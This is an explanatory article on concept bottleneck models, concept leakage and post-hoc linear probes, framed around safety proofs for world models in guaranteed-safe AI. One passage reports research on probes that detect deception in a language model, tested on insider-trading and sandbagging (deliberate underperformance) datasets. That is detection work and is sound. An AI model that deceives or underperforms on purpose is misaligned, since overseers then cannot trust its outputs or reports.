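# Concept bottleneck models and concept leakage, compared with post-hoc probes

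## Named concepts, learned models and safety arguments

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named human concepts from its input, then makes its final prediction from those concepts alone. Such a model for knee X-rays might estimate whether a bone spur is present before it grades the arthritis, and a doctor can read and correct the intermediate value. The main alternative is a post-hoc probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept from a model that has already been trained. People use both to learn what the numbers inside a model represent. Bottlenecks have a known defect called leakage, in which a value that should hold only the concept also carries other information.

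Named concepts matter to anyone who wants to prove something about a learned system. A proof that a car brakes for pedestrians, for example, has to refer to pedestrians, but the car's neural network contains only numbers.

### Activations and learned representations

One example is a driving model, a neural network that receives a camera image and outputs a command such as "accelerate" or "decelerate". The concept of interest is "pedestrian ahead". It has a human name, and people can label each image yes or no for it.

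Layers of simple units compute the command from the image. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce its activation. The common ReLU function changes a negative sum to zero and leaves a positive sum as it is, so a unit that receives 0.5, 2.0 and 1.0 with weights 1.0, 0.8 and −0.6 has an activation of 0.5 + 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.5. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the activations change with every image. A layer's activations are its representation of the image. The representation is called "learned" because a training procedure, not an engineer, sets the weights.

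Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, a penalty based on how the model's command compares with what a human driver did. No term in the loss concerns pedestrians. A network must brake for people to score well, so information about people has to reach the output, but it need not be confined to any one unit.

Suppose a layer passes its list of activations h to the next layer, which computes the weighted sums Wh. For any invertible matrix A, a second network could use Ah in place of h and WA⁻¹ in place of W. It would compute WA⁻¹Ah = Wh, so its sums, commands and loss would be identical to the first network's. If one number in h tracked pedestrians, A could spread that information across hundreds of units without changing the loss. Particular architectures limit which of these mixtures training can reach, but the loss itself does not favor keeping the information in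 one unit.

Correlation causes a second problem. If nearly every pedestrian in the training footage stands at a zebra crossing, a unit that responds to white stripes reduces the loss about as well as one that responds to people. An engineer who watched the stripe unit respond to similar footage would probably mislabel it as a pedestrian unit.

A concept link is the claim that an internal variable of a model stands for a named concept. For example, "Unit 212 stands for 'pedestrian ahead'" is a concept link, but it is false for the stripe detector.

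### World models

Unlike the driving model, which turns images into commands, a world model predicts what happens next. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) gives the standard form, which takes the current state or observation and an action, and predicts the next state or a sequence of states. For the car, it would take the current scene and the command "decelerate" and predict the scene a second later. The camera does not show the child behind the parked van, so a good world model also has to estimate what might be there and update that estimate as new images arrive.

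In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict, and proposes defining one as a compression of the physical world's state transitions under finite computing resources. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) deliberately leaves open whether the state consists of pixels, learned features, objects, symbols, or only quantities that matter for the decision, such as rewards. A system can therefore satisfy the definition without having a variable for pedestrians. The Shanghai team wants understanding to come before prediction, but accepts that a model built for prediction can be less interpretable if its simulations are accurate. Accurate predictions of street scenes are therefore weak evidence that any part of the model corresponds to a named concept such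 as "pedestrian".

### The guaranteed-safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, May 2024) made world models part of a safety argument when it proposed that AI systems in critical uses should come with quantitative guarantees, as aircraft and nuclear plants do. It argues that testing supports a failure-rate estimate only while conditions stay the same. For example, a million test miles without an intervention suggest a failure rate below one per million miles, but that estimate no longer holds once human drivers get used to autonomous cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

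The proposal has three parts.

- The *world model* takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. It returns a set because some ignorance does not reduce to a single probability.
- The *safety specification* assigns each pair of policy (the rule by which the AI picks actions) and world model a value between 0 and 1, for example the probability that the car completes a journey without hitting anyone.
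- The *verifier* is an algorithm that computes or bounds that value. The system qualifies if the result lies in a range that society has declared acceptable.

Each part is graded by level. World models range from level 0, which means having no model, to level 4, a model with a proof that it soundly abstracts the laws of physics. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, and level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, and Dalrymple and colleagues want level 8 or above, which requires at least a bound on how much of the space of cases remains unchecked.

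The guarantee holds relative to the world model, and the paper includes a simple calculation of how errors in the model weaken it. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this lower bound is about 37 per cent.

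One objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that it at least makes explicit the assumptions about the world that every safety strategy relies on. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. But this last answer supports only the existence of an accurate model, and a safety specification needs one whose variables people can name.

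In this framework, the AI that chooses the actions may stay opaque, provided the verifier can check its behaviour against a world model that people understand. Dalrymple and colleagues think this may be easier than making the whole system readable, since the rules of chess are far simpler than a policy that plays chess well. Whether it is easier in a given domain is, in their view, an empirical question.

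### From human words to a proof

A specification might contain the rule "if a pedestrian is ahead, decelerate". Neural network verifiers work with numerical constraints, so someone has to express "pedestrian ahead" numerically.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) illustrates this difficulty with stop signs. To define a stop sign by its pixels, an engineer would have to capture every position, shape and angle in which one can appear, and anyone who could do that would not need machine learning. The paper instead trains a second network, g, to recognise stop signs and uses its output in place of a written definition. The driving network f must then satisfy the rule that if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate", which a solver can try to prove for every possible image x. Dalrymple and colleagues include the same method at level 4 out of 7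 on their scale of specifications, where formal logic is at the top and the neural components are concept links, described as "learned bindings of certain human concepts to real physical states".

In the next example, pedestrians replace stop signs, and P means that a pedestrian really is in front of the car when the camera takes image x.

- Proved: for every x, if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".
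- Wanted: whenever P holds, f(x) = "decelerate".
- Missing: whenever P holds, g(x) = "yes".

The missing line is one half of the concept link, and the verifier has not checked it. If g overlooks a man in a dark coat, the proof does not constrain how the car responds to him. The proof is still valid because it refers only to g's output. If g never outputs "yes", every driving network satisfies the rule, including one that always accelerates.

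Xie and colleagues built a working verifier. On German traffic signs, it proved a rule of this form for every network they tried, but the images were 16 by 16 pixels and the hidden layers had at most a dozen units. On handwritten digits, it found a counterexample in every run that finished. They suspect that the low resolution explains the success on traffic signs. They also advise training g on different data from f, to avoid systematic errors. In the zebra crossing example, if both networks learned to respond to stripes, they would agree on the same wrong images and the verifier would still prove the rule.

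Suppose, using made-up figures, that a pedestrian is ahead in 1 per cent of images and that g misses 2 per cent of those. The proof then fails to protect a person in up to one image in 5,000. The 2 per cent would also come from a test set, so a statement that the verifier established for all images now depends on a measurement over some of them, which is the kind of evidence the framework was meant to improve on.

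Which errors matter depends on how the rule uses the term. In "if a pedestrian is ahead, decelerate", the dangerous error is failing to detect a pedestrian. In "accelerate only if the crossing is clear", it is classifying an occupied crossing as clear. Every term needs its own link, and the possible failures add up. If ten terms each fail in at most one case in a thousand, the guarantee is only that all ten are correct in at least 99 per cent of cases.

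Dalrymple and colleagues point to a partial solution in work by Seshia, one of their co-authors, which specifies safety for the whole vehicle and gives the object detector no specification of its own. The rule then concerns the distance between the car and any person in the world model, where "person" is a variable that engineers wrote in by hand, so no unit in the detector has to stand for anything. But the variable still has to be linked to real people, and the world model must now provide that link by correctly describing what people look like to a camera, including in the dark and in the rain.

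### The proposal since 2024

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its research areas but acknowledges that world models with formal guarantees remain hard to construct. It illustrates a related method, turning learned skills into verified code, by noting that a physicist can usually program a rocket-steering algorithm but not the image processing they use to recognise their own mother. Concepts such as "pedestrian" pose the same difficulty, because people can recognise pedestrians but usually cannot program how they do it.

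Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 paper, has since developed a design called Scientist AI, a predictor that assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language, so its internal variables have names from the start. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gave a hopeful view of these variables, arguing that a preference for compact theories naturally favours the kind of explanations humans give. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, are more cautious. They argue that a variable whose hidden meaning differed from its stated one would compress the data less well, because it has to cohere with paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions of the same statement. But they classify this conclusion as an assumption to be tested in any real system, and write that linguistic competence alone does not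 guarantee that a variable has "the intended denotation". They also accept that beliefs never expressed in words could persist inside the network.

Other researchers want to learn the readable part alongside the predictive one. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for agents that refine a predictive model while building a symbolic abstraction that a verifier can work on. The paper is a research vision, with early results on measuring how far the abstraction departs from the model.

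The British research funder ARIA committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme which Dalrymple launched. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that he had cancelled the machine-learning strand because general-purpose models were improving so fast that most of the abilities it was meant to develop would arrive anyway. The programme later dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis she wrote as its new director in May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely.

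ARIA's stated reasons for the move are the pace of AI and the urgency of cyber defence. They don't include the difficulty of naming concepts, but the move favours domains where that difficulty is small. Engineers can define a memory address or a network packet exactly, inside the machine, but nobody can define a pedestrian that way. Ammann also observes that as AI agents take over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Where a specification uses everyday words, those assumptions include its concept links, and making proofs easier to find does not support them.

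To link a named concept to part of a model, researchers can search a trained model's activations for the concept, usually with a post-hoc probe, or train the model on concept labels so that a chosen variable represents it, as in a concept bottleneck model. Searching after training may turn up a pattern that the model never uses. Training on concept labels fixes the variable's name in advance, but the variable can still come to encode information beyond the named concept.

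### Entropy and mutual information

To state how much more, one needs a measure of information. Entropy measures uncertainty, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time has 0.47 bits, since its result is easier to guess, and a two-headed coin has none.

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

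I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose a friend calls out the result of a fair coin flip. If the friend is always right, the call carries 1 bit of information about the coin. If the friend is right nine times in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the call carries 0.53. If the friend guesses without looking, the call carries nothing. A friend who is always wrong also conveys the full bit, because the listener can reverse every call. High mutual information therefore shows that someone who knows how a variable encodes a concept could recover the concept from it, but a concept link requires more than this.

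Accuracy is different from information. If one image in ten shows a pedestrian ahead, a detector that always answers "no" is right 90 per cent of the time, but its answers carry zero bits of information about whether a pedestrian is there.

Leakage needs one more step. Flip two fair coins, A and B, and let a message report coin A as a number: 0.9 or 0.8 for heads, 0.2 or 0.1 for tails. Anyone who rounds the number learns A and nothing else. But let the sender use the higher number of each pair whenever B lands heads. The message M now gives away both coins. The information it carries about B, for someone who already knows A, is the conditional mutual information:

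I(M; B | A) = H(B | A) − H(B | A, M) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

A driving model can leak information about the road through its value for "pedestrian ahead". Suppose the value is 0.9 for a pedestrian on a dry road and 0.8 for a pedestrian on a wet road. Both round to "yes", so the concept accuracy on those images is perfect, but the part of the model that chooses the command can use the difference to tell whether the road is wet.

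## What a post-hoc probe shows

Suppose a company already runs the driving network from the earlier example and wants to know whether the network represents pedestrians. Its engineers freeze the weights and collect a few thousand images that people labelled "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". They run each image through the network, record the activations h at one layer, and train a post-hoc probe to predict the label from h.

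### Training a linear probe

Most probes are linear. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant and converts the result to a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

With h = (1.5, 0.2, 0.9), w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −2, the sum is 3 − 0.2 + 0.45 − 2 = 1.25 and p is about 0.78, which counts as "pedestrian". Training looks for the w and b that minimise the loss

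L = −Σ [c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p)]

over the labelled images, where c is 1 if the image shows a pedestrian and 0 if it does not. The engineers then measure accuracy on images they held back. For a quantity such as the distance to the pedestrian, they fit w and b by linear regression and report R², the share of the variation in the true value that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

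*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the technique to Alain and Bengio, who trained linear classifiers on the activations of two image-recognition networks. Researchers keep the probe simple because a complex one could itself compute the concept from lower-level features in h.

### Concept activation vectors

The weights w also define a direction, and moving the activations along it raises the probe's output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used such directions to measure how sensitive a network's decisions are to a concept. To test the concept "striped" for the class "zebra", their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), takes four steps.

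1. Collect images of striped things (30 in some experiments) and a set of random images.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations at one layer. Take the vector v of length 1 that is perpendicular to the boundary and points to the striped side.
3. For each zebra image, compute how fast the network's zebra score would change if the activations moved along v. This is the directional derivative S = ∇F(h) · v, where F is the part of the network that turns h into the zebra score.
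4. Report the share of zebra images for which S is positive.

A TCAV score of 0.9 means that moving the model's activations slightly towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for 90% of zebra images. Any two sets of images yield a vector, even if the "concept" images are chosen at random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

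TCAV goes further than an ordinary probe because it takes the rest of the network into account. But it counts only the sign of S, so a network that depends heavily on stripes and one that barely responds to them can get the same score. The vector also reflects whatever the example images have in common. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, probably because of the suits and ties in the CEO photographs.

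### Present, represented and used

People take a high probe score as support for three different claims:

- *Present:* the activations contain information about the concept, so their mutual information with it is above zero.
- *Represented:* the network has a variable that follows the concept itself, and not just something that usually accompanies it.
- *Used:* the network's output depends on that variable.

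A network can be linked to a concept only if it represents that concept. Explaining the network's behaviour in terms of the concept also requires showing that the network uses it.

The network that learned to respond to zebra crossings shows that some of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 test images contain a pedestrian, that 475 of these pedestrians are at crossings, and that 475 of the 500 images without pedestrians have no crossing. A probe that puts all its weight on the stripe unit is right on 950 images but misses all 25 pedestrians who are not at crossings. Its answers provide 0.71 bits of information about whether a pedestrian is present, out of a possible 1 bit. Information about pedestrians is present, and the network uses the unit, but the unit represents stripes. An engineer who increased the unit's activation would see the car brake and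 might well take this as confirmation that the unit represented pedestrians.

### Control tasks and untrained networks

Even the claim that information is present needs care, because the probe may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, a language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags. They also built a control task that gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The structure of English does not predict these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

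A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 per cent on the real task but also 92.8 per cent on the random tags, so its high score on the real task was weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity, so the choice of measure could reverse a conclusion about which layer is better.

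*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for baselines but criticises the control task as a memory exercise that does not resemble language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. Researchers still adapt the idea. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes the internal states of language models as they reason step by step. A probe could score well just by detecting how far along the chain a state lies, so one of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat that control.

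Hewitt and Liang's check concerns the probe, but the network can also make probing too easy. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth function of the input from a random network with enough units. They tested this on DINOv3, an image model, using drawn scenes of people and animals. A linear probe recovered the figures' positions with an average R² of 0.88. On a copy of DINOv3 with random weights, a carefully tuned probe still reached 0.66. Training improved the result, especially for the small animals, but a researcher who had never probed the random copy would have credited training with the full 0.88.

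### Concepts and their correlates

The network in the zebra-crossing example had no pedestrian variable, but a probe can go wrong even if the network has a perfect one. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved this for max-margin probes, which choose the boundary farthest from the nearest training examples.

A small example shows why. Let a layer have two activations, one for people and one for stripes, and let the training set contain four images:

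| Image | Person activation | Stripe activation |
|---|---|---|
| Faint pedestrian at a crossing | 1 | 1 |
| Obvious pedestrian, no crossing | 3 | −1 |
| Murky empty road | −1 | −1 |
| Plainly empty crossing | −3 | 1 |

The sign of the person activation classifies all four images correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both activations equally also classifies all four correctly, but with a margin of √2 (about 1.41). Training therefore selects the mixed probe, although the stripes add nothing to accuracy. When a faint pedestrian appears away from a crossing, with activations (1, −1), the mixed probe's sum is zero, so it gives no classification. The person activation alone would have classified the image correctly. Kumar and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, ordinary logistic loss leads to the same boundary if training continues long enough.

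Tests on unfamiliar data fit this account. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* recounts that probes trained to separate true statements from false ones failed on simple negations, which suggests that they had learned something that only correlated with truth in the training data. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for a writer's language proficiency lost 37.9 per cent of their performance on new collections of learners' texts. The paper attributes the loss to correlates such as the language and topic of the texts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's models also perform poorly on very long inputs and conversations of several turns.

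A network can represent a concept even when a probe for it fails to transfer to new datasets. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on three other datasets. They split the activations into principal components, the directions along which the training examples vary most, and had a language model judge which of these seemed to concern deception in general. Probes restricted to those components closed 78 per cent of the gap to an idealised probe on a dataset about insider trading, and 25 per cent on one about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The activations already contained a direction that transferred, but the ordinary probe had given too much weight to surface features of its training set.

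Sometimes no linear probe can recover the concepts a layer encodes. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) study superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions. This is possible if only a few concepts are active at a time. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, they calculate that a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them and a linear one needs about 20,000. A typical language-model layer has 4,096. In such a layer, a linear probe can be perfect on its training distribution and still fail when familiar concepts occur in new combinations.

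Kutluozen and colleagues propose a more direct check on whether a network represents a set of concepts, which is to run the regression backwards, from the concepts to the activations. In DINOv3, a probe predicted positions from the activations with an R² of 0.88, but the positions explained only 18 per cent of the variation in the activations. When they trained a probe on one drawing style and tested it on another, the average correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65. However, a general-purpose image model has much to encode besides position, and a concept can matter a great deal while explaining little of a layer's variation, as they acknowledge in a caveat about low-variance directions. The backward test is therefore better evidence that a concept does not dominate a layer than that the layer has no variable for it.

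### Erasing a concept to test for use

If a network uses a concept, removing the concept should damage its performance. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a test. They trained a linear probe for a property and projected its direction out of the activations:

h′ = h − (w · h / |w|²) w

After this step w · h′ is zero, so that probe gives the same output for every input. A new probe may still detect the property along another direction, so they repeated the process until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to the rest of the network. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

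The study tested BERT, a language model that predicts words. Before any erasure, BERT was right about 94 per cent of the time when given the whole sentence, including the word it had to predict.

| Property erased | Probe accuracy before erasure (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure (%) | Word prediction after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
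| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Named-entity type | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasing the property. A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, against 59 per cent for guessing, but erasing that information did not harm BERT's word predictions when the target word was visible. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, erasure lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Erasing grammatical relations did more damage, but removing 738 random directions was nearly as destructive, so the result is weaker evidence that BERT uses those relations.

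Kumar and colleagues found that when a probe's direction mixes the concept with a correlated feature, erasing that direction also removes information the network needs for other reasons. To demonstrate this, they built classifiers that did not use the concept, by training them only on examples with the same concept value. One classifier detected number words in sentences, and the concept to erase was sentence length. Erasing length should not have affected accuracy, but accuracy eventually fell to 50 per cent, the level of random guessing, and it fell faster the more strongly length was correlated with the task. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on length. Stopping early did not solve the problem, because the first rounds of erasure mixed length information with task information and made the classifier more sensitive to length.

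Elazar and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In a further control, they gave the true value of the erased property back to the model, retrained the last stage and checked whether performance recovered. For parts of speech, it returned to 92.7 per cent. This suggests that the erasure destroyed little unrelated information, but retraining also allows the model to start relying on a label it had ignored.

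Another approach is patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of the network into another and see how the output changes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applied patching to image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. Looking for the count only where probes scored best would therefore have led a researcher to activations that no longer affected the answer.

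### Probes on learned world models

The guaranteed-safe AI proposal needs a world model with variables that people can name, so it matters whether probes can find such variables in existing world models. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks that learn to simulate Atari games. In Breakout, a linear probe on IRIS predicted the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 and its vertical position with an R² of 0.58. It predicted the paddle's position almost perfectly, but so did a probe on the raw pixels. The pixel probe scored below zero on the ball's position, so only the ball results are evidence that the model had extracted anything.

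To test whether IRIS uses the information the probe reads, Zhang also shifted IRIS's activations along the probe's direction. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. However, a large enough shift in almost any direction will disturb a network, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The test also measured only how much the prediction changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to where the shift should have put it.

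*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) contains a clearer example of a circular test. Alam trained a probe on the activations of VideoMAE, a video model, to tell physically possible videos from impossible ones, and it reached 70 per cent accuracy. Adding the probe's direction to the activations drove the probe's estimate that a video was impossible to 1, and subtracting it drove the estimate to 0. But if w is the probe's direction, h the activations and α the scale of the push, then w · (h + αw) = w · h + α|w|², so a push along w must raise the probe's output, whatever the network does with the information. Alam also found that pushes after layer 5 had no effect and takes this as evidence that the physics is localised, but the probe takes its input from layer 5, which later layers cannot influence.

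*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence, from larger video models. Probes on V-JEPA 2 distinguished possible from impossible videos at near chance in the early layers, but with about 85 to 95 per cent accuracy roughly a third of the way through the model. Suppressing the local processing of certain attention heads in that region damaged performance on physics and left ordinary image classification almost intact, so the test did not depend on the probe's own output. The direction of an object's motion was spread over dozens of dimensions, and it was nearly unrelated to the directions in the model's activations that separated possible from impossible videos. This does not look like the variables of a physics engine. A specification that mentioned the direction of motion would have to refer to the whole pattern across those dozens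 of dimensions.

A world model also has to predict future states, and a probe on the present state does not test this. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) studied three leading designs on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Probes recovered positions well, with errors usually 0 to 7 per cent as large as those of a shuffled control, and velocities less well, at 3 to 22 per cent. Yet none of the models that learned from images followed the real dynamics faithfully, and on the cart task their predictions drifted from the true motion within 30 steps. To show that probes can miss prediction errors, the researchers gave a controller the exact state and added noise only to its predictions. The probes stayed perfect while the controller's performance fell. Such prediction errors could still undermine a safety proof about what a car will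 do next, even if the link for "pedestrian" were correct in the current frame.

### The case for probes

Many of these failures concern what people infer from probes, and the practical advantages remain. Probing leaves the network unchanged, so it requires no retraining and cannot reduce the network's accuracy. An engineer can add a concept years after training with a modest set of labelled examples, and can probe an expensive model that someone else built. An engineer can even turn a set of probes into a bottleneck layer.

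Leaving the network unchanged also gives a better measurement of what it has learned. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, compared linear probes on frozen networks with the common practice of fine-tuning the whole network to predict the quantity of interest. They tested a network that had learned to predict planetary orbits on 50 sets of orbits with unfamiliar conditions. The probe's estimates of gravitational force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values. The fine-tuned network's estimates had a correlation of 0.05, because fine-tuning on narrow data had overwritten what the network had learned before. Fine-tuning could also add information that the original network lacked. On simulated supernovas, which the original networks predicted badly, a probe was off by 140 per cent on average, correctly reflecting that weakness, while the fine-tuned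 version was off by only 18 per cent.

A frozen probe cannot repair the weakness it exposes, though, because changing the network requires training. In a small simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues trained networks to report two known variables through a linear output. All the networks learned the task perfectly, but the two variables explained 99 per cent of the variation in activations in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, and 78 per cent in those trained without it. Training on named variables can therefore shape how a network represents them, to a degree that depends on the details of the training.

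## How a concept bottleneck model is built and trained

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) uses concept labels while the network is still learning. It has two parts. The concept encoder g turns an input x, such as an X-ray, into k numbers, one for each named concept. The task head f turns those numbers into the final prediction:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x))

Hats mark the model's predictions, and c and y are the labels people assign. The task head never receives the image x, so information from the image can reach the final prediction only through the k concept values.

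Researchers built models of this kind for faces and animals in 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with a simple method. An engineer resizes one layer of an ordinary network to k units and adds a penalty for every difference between a unit's output and its concept label. The model needs concept labels only during training and can then work from the image alone.

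The concept layer can do exactly the same arithmetic as a linear probe, and *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) attributes the difference between them to the loss and to when the concept labels are used. In a CBM, the labels train the concept layer and also the layers below it, and the rest of the model depends on the concept values.

### One X-ray through the model

Radiologists grade arthritis of the knee by signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed space between the bones. Suppose a model has only these two concepts, each on a scale from 0 to 3, and that its task head has learned the rule

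grade = 0.2 + 0.6 × narrowing + 0.4 × spur

The numbers are made up, and real heads are usually more complicated. An X-ray then passes through the model as follows.

1. The encoder receives the image and outputs 2.0 for narrowing and 1.8 for spur.
2. The head computes 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.72 = 2.12, or roughly grade 2.
3. A radiologist looks at the image, sees that the supposed spur is an artefact, and replaces 1.8 with 0.
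4. The head recomputes the grade as 0.2 + 1.2 + 0 = 1.4.

Steps 3 and 4 are an intervention. The radiologist changes a value in the model, not anything in the patient's knee, and the encoder does not run again. In an example from Koh and colleagues, reducing the swelling in a knee might not improve the arthritis, but correcting a wrong value for "swelling" can still improve the predicted grade if swelling and arthritis usually occur together.

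An intervention also shows what the model would have predicted with a different concept value. With a spur value of 0, this model would certainly have predicted 1.4, because the prediction follows from the head's arithmetic. That arithmetic doesn't establish whether the original 1.8 stood for a bone spur, which depends on the concept link.

### Three training schemes

L_C measures the error in one concept value, and L_Y measures the error in the final prediction. The index i runs over training images and j over concepts. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of fitting f and g.

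*Independent training* fits the two parts separately, and the head learns from the true concepts:

g: minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)

f: minimise Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)

*Sequential training* fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits the head to the encoder's predictions:

f: minimise Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

*Joint training* fits both parts at once:

f and g: minimise Σᵢ [L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)]

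When the model is in use, an independent head receives inputs that differ from its training data. If the encoder tends to output 1.5 for spurs that radiologists grade 2, a head trained on the radiologists' grades will underestimate the severity of the disease. A sequential head learns to compensate for the encoder's systematic errors. Joint training also lets the task loss change the encoder. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), joint training often gives the best task accuracy but lets concepts drift from their intended meanings, which is one cause of leakage. Independent training keeps the concepts closest to human usage, and sequential training is a compromise between the two.

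The weight λ sets how much concept errors count in joint training. Suppose one encoder gives a task loss of 0.30 and a concept loss of 0.10, and another gives 0.25 and 0.20. At λ = 1 the total losses are 0.40 and 0.45, so training favors the first encoder, which has the more accurate concepts. At λ = 0.1 the totals are 0.31 and 0.27, so training favors the second.

As λ approaches zero, the concept labels lose their influence on training, and the model becomes an ordinary network with a layer of k units that need not correspond to the named concepts. As λ grows without limit, even a tiny improvement in concept prediction outweighs any improvement on the task, so the encoder becomes the one that sequential training would produce, and the head adapts to it.

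### What reaches the task head

CBMs also differ in the form of the concept values. Suppose an encoder gives a probability of 0.7 that a bird has black wings.

| Variant | What the task head receives for "black wings" |
|---|---|
| Hard | 1 |
| Soft | 0.7 |
| Logit | 0.85 |
| Concept embedding | A list of numbers, mixed from two lists in the ratio 0.7 to 0.3 |
| Hybrid | 0.7, along with further numbers that have no names |

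*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines hard and soft models by the input the head receives after training. A hard model rounds each concept probability to 0 or 1, so the head receives 1 for both 0.51 and 0.99. A soft model passes on the probability itself, which makes leakage possible, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested a sampled variant between the two, which draws several sets of 0s and 1s according to the probabilities, runs the head on each set, and averages the predictions.

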